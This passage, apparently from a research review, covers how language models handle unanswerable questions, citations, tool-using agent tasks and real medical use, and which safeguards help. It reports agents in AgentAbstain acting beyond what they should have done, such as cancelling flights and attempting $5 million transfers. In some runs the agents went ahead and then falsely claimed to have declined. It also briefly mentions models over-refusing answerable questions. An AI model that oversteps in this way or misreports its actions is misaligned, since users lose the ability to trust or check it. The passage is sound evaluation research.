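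Terven and colleagues got worse results on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA. Every method scored below zero on NQ-Open, including the selector. It answered 9.5% of the questions, and 43.0% of those answers were counted as wrong before the marking corrections described earlier.

Even these tests resemble the training conditions. NQ-Open is another set of short factual questions. The MedQA prompts listed "I don't know" as a fifth option and stated the penalty, as in training, whereas a patient who types a question into a chatbot does not include either.

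## From exam questions to deployed use

Even the tests that offered an "I don't know" option gave the model a clear question and a short list of answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help gives it no options. The question may leave out an important fact or assume something false, and the conversation may last several turns. The model may have tools that search the web or transfer money. A person then has to interpret the answer and decide what to do about it.

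Researchers have studied each of these changes, mostly by simulating use. Their questions came from existing collections, from testers, or from a second language model playing the user. Only an experiment at Oxford had members of the public talk to the chatbots, and the participants worked from written cases instead of their own symptoms.

### Answers without options

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, gave several models more than 22,000 prompts like the questions people might ask about health, taxes and benefits. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers matched official sources, but quality varied a lot, especially on specialised or unusual queries. The models attempted every query and rarely indicated a lack of knowledge, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for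 example, incorrectly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

One of the models tested, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions in Şenol and colleagues' test. Both results can be right, because half of that test's questions had no answer, while questions about public services usually have one. But a model's caution on a test designed to provoke abstention seems to be weak evidence of its caution in everyday use.

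Tests with invented subjects may be especially likely to overestimate how often a model will abstain in deployed use. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about made-up artworks and research papers, and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and had more trouble with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure title because it leaves some trace in the training data, while a made-up one matches nothing there. This resembles OpenAI's example of the model that knows a little Māori. A test with invented diseases could therefore overestimate how often a model would abstain when a patient asks about a real but rare disease.

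The comparison used only 100 questions of each type. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning turned on, particularly on obscure items, while DeepSeek's model tended to abstain less. All the models abstained far more on these short questions than when they wrote long answers.

### Missing facts and false assumptions

An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to test what models do when some of that information is missing. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those in which abstaining is sometimes right, and added modified maths and science questions. The benchmark contains 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sort into six overlapping kinds.

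| Kind of question | Why it has no definite answer |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The situation described lacks a necessary fact |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know |

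Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight, which they count as abstaining. They also count caveats, expressions of doubt and partial answers. This definition is much broader than leaving an exam question blank, so the test should be easier to pass.

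The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. That share ranged from nearly all on one set of famously unknown facts to almost none on MediQ, a medical set. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Modest differences between models could therefore be judging errors, but those errors are unlikely to hide a large effect of model size.

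More accurate models did not consistently abstain better. They abstained better on school maths problems with the key facts removed, but they abstained less on questions about recent events. Perhaps a model that has learned more about the world also has more outdated answers to give.

Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built from. One is DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other is s1.1, which was built from Qwen 2.5 32B. This is a good design because both models in each pair have the same size and original knowledge. But two pairs are too few to tell how much the effect varies among developers.

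Both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, whereas leading developers also use reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a series of models that a developer released after each stage of training, and found that the reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, lowered abstention. This is consistent with the argument in the previous section that rewarding only right answers discourages abstention, but it comes from a single series of small models.

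The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned, so the 24% is better read as evidence of a problem with one way of training than with reasoning in general.

Newer models can also fail to challenge a false assumption. BullshitBench consists of 100 plausible-sounding but nonsensical questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. One asks how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of the questions and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on about 35%, while Anthropic's models led the ranking. The ten-point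 gap between the two versions could be due to chance, since the test has only 100 questions. GPT-5.5 did well on MetaMedQA, and a user who knew only that score would probably not expect it to accept more than a third of the BullshitBench questions.

### Conversations that cite sources

HalluHard's main test has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the first two answers and asks a natural follow-up question after each, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim.

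To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming. They took up to five claims from each answer. A judging program then searched the web, read the cited sources in full where it could, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, a whole answer failed if it used a software package or function that doesn't exist.

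| | Medicine | Law | Research | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 95.3% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 74.0% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 48.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 95.7% | 67.1% | 92.9% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
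| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These rates measure how often a reader who followed the citation would find no support for the claim. They do not mean that 86% of Opus 4.5's medical claims were false, because a true claim also fails if the cited source doesn't support it. A model without web access has to cite from memory. Missing support matters a lot to a lawyer, who has to be able to produce the case, and perhaps less to a patient who never opens the link.

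Each rate is also a kind of selective risk, because it covers only the claims a model made and not the topics it declined to discuss. Fan and colleagues don't report coverage in the long conversations, so the test can't show whether a low rate comes from better knowledge or more caution.

Stronger models did better on average. OpenAI's and Anthropic's larger models had lower rates than their smaller ones, and GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5. The gain varied by subject. GPT-5-mini, which isn't in the table, did much worse than GPT-5 on law (63.5%) but about the same on medicine (92.7%).

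GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on the MedMCQA exam, slightly behind GPT-5. In HalluHard's medical column, the two OpenAI models failed on about 93% of claims and Sonnet on 86%. The exam scores would not have predicted this order. The two studies may have used different reasoning settings, and three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that models with the same exam score can differ in how well they support their claims.

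In the subjects that required citations, error rates also rose over the course of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again later, and Fan and colleagues think models build on their own mistakes. This cannot happen on an exam where every question starts afresh. In programming, the error rate fell in later turns, apparently because follow-up questions were narrower.

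More reasoning had mixed effects. On law questions, GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% at high effort, with a small rise in between. Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting. Because Opus made more claims at high effort, the number of unsupported claims among those checked rose from about 547 to 651, which made its full answers slightly worse for readers.

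### Agents that can act

When a model controls tools, failing to abstain can mean doing something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings, with tools for jobs such as sending email or booking travel. Each pair consists of a normal task and a version with one detail changed so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

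The details fall into eight categories. In five, the agent could spot the problem before using a tool: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting requirements, unusually high stakes, or no suitable tool. In the other three, the agent discovers the problem while working, when a tool fails, sources conflict, or a new risk appears. For example, several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

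An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The next table shows how three of the models did. The last column is the product of the first two, which is roughly the share of pairs a model would pass if its successes on the two versions were independent.

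| | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 40% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 48% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so whether a model could do a task barely predicted whether it would decline the altered version.

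Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.25 between acting correctly and abstaining correctly. This is very weak evidence that capable agents are worse at abstaining, since one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation is based on 136 points, one for each model in each category, so it partly reflects differences between the categories. When requirements conflicted, for instance, models acted correctly 90% of the time and abstained correctly only 41% of the time. The correlation is statistically significant if all 136 points are independent. If there were only 17 independent points, one for each model, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in three.

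We should also expect some negative correlation even if models differ only in how readily they act. A model that acts more readily will pass more of the normal tasks and fail more of the altered ones, however well it can tell them apart. Liu and colleagues score the normal version by whether the agent took the required action, not by how well it did the whole job, so their measure of acting partly reflects this readiness. Their data support the conclusion that success at acting doesn't predict success at abstaining, but they are poor evidence that more capable models abstain worse. GPT-4o, one of the oldest models tested, came last, and newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than earlier ones. However, newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models acted better and abstained worse.

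Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tie on the pairs, but they would perform differently in deployment. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and should decline 50 of them. At the rates in the table, Gemini would fail about 90 of the 950 ordinary tasks and mishandle 17 of the 50 it should decline. Opus would fail about 223 and mishandle 10 or 11. Choosing Opus therefore avoids about seven mishandled tasks but adds about 133 failures on ordinary ones, which is worthwhile only if mishandling a task is more than about 20 times as bad as failing an ordinary one.

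Not all of the failures to abstain were harmful. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it took no critical action but never told the user there was a problem. In 19.7%, it went ahead. In another 2.6%, it went ahead and then claimed to have declined, which is worse than a plain error because the user has no reason to check. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated bank account didn't hold enough money.

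Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when they only had to write a report. The judge classed 63% of responses as refusals in the first case and 62% in the second. An agent that took the consequences of a mistake into account would have refused more often in the first case. The similar rates also fit the finding that models barely respond to the size of a stated penalty.

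Language models wrote the tasks and built the simulated settings, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Each tested model attempted each task only once.

### The same question on different days

An exam score usually comes from a single run of the test, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and compared the answers with its own. The questions ranged from simple facts to asylum support and whether voters need identification. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots were accurate on many questions and that none repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive topics. But some gave outdated facts as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

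The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, because of the women's team. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini once calculated small-boat arrivals for the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total. It subtracted correctly, but the total also included arrivals on 1 August.

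Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is that chatbots give right, outdated and wrong answers in the same confident tone. If so, users can't apply a confidence threshold, because they can't tell from the wording which answers to doubt. However, the test can't provide a general error rate. Asking five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks would yield about 7,700 answers, but they would all be answers to the same 22 questions.

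Inconsistent answers can be useful if software checks for them. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT judged over 700 claims as true or false, ten times each. It was right about 80% of the time. The "D" refers to its score of 60% after adjusting for guessing, since it got 30 of the 50 percentage points available above chance. For some claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A person who asks about such a claim once sees one confident verdict. Asking twice would produce conflicting answers about half the time, and asking three times would do so about three-quarters of the time.

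In a separate trial running since February 2026, Full Fact's reporters ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about a circulating claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models said an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window was real. Some but not all of the chatbots later corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact's article. The reporters chose claims that were already misleading people, so these errors are not typical of everyday questions, but they do show that a chatbot can be most confidently wrong when it has no reliable source to look up yet.

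### What users do with the answers

All the studies so far stop once the model has answered. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), at Oxford, tested what happens next in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The rest used whatever source they liked.

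| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models could identify the conditions when they received the full scenario, but most of that ability was lost in conversation. Users often left out details the model needed. They also omitted relevant conditions from their answers after chatbots had mentioned them.

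Accuracy in choosing an action fell much less, partly because the models were not very good at it on their own. The figure for choosing an action deserves as much attention as the 94.9%, since going to hospital in time matters more than knowing the name of the disease.

Bean and colleagues did not measure abstention directly, but Kirichenko and colleagues count asking for missing details as abstention, and more of that might have helped. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated patients, the results did not predict how the people would fail. This is a reason to be careful with HalluHard, where a language model plays the user, because a simulated user asks clear follow-up questions and doesn't misread the answer.

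This evidence is limited because the participants were not ill, and people describing their own pain may notice and report different things. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. Still, this is the strongest direct evidence that a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach the person who needs it.

According to Computer Weekly, the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or trust the system more than themselves. A wrong answer can therefore get through even when a person makes the final decision.

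### Safeguards around the model

Organisations can usually add safeguards to a model, so it would be unfair to judge deployed systems only by how models behave without them. Web search is the best-tested safeguard here. In HalluHard, it cut Opus 4.5's average rate of unsupported claims from 60.0% to 30.2%, and its rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%. This is a bigger improvement than any from choosing a larger model of the same generation.

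Search made little difference to GPT-5.2 on law or to Opus on programming, where the rates rose by two or three points. Search also changed the kind of error that remained. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the cited source was wrong or didn't exist. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims whose cited source was real but didn't support them.

| Research questions | Source wrong or missing | Real source, claim unsupported |
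|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but left its unsupported claims almost unchanged. This may be partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A reviewer who only checks that each link leads to a real paper would miss most of either model's remaining errors.

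Proper human review is slow. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers, or roughly five minutes per claim. A law firm might accept that delay for a court filing, but a public chatbot could not have its answers checked this way.

A checking program is cheaper. HalluHard's judge matched the students' decisions about whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An organisation could use a similar program to withhold unsupported claims instead of only counting them. Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims are unsupported, as with Opus and web search, and that the program is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would release about 62 supported claims and four unsupported ones, reducing the error rate among released claims from 30% to about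 6%, but it would also withhold about eight supported claims. This estimate is rough because Fan and colleagues checked the judge on only one subject, and nobody has shown that its errors are spread evenly. But it suggests that a model combined with a checking program could be much more reliable than the model alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models also abstained more when given a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. They don't think this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. A hospital could still add such a prompt in an afternoon, provided it also checks that the model hasn't started declining questions it could answer.

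Software can require a check before an agent takes any action that changes something. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks for clarification, verifies the fact or hands the task to someone else. There is good reason to expect this to work, because a checkpoint could often use information the agent has already read. In the three categories where the problem appeared during the task, agents had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the cases where they failed to abstain.
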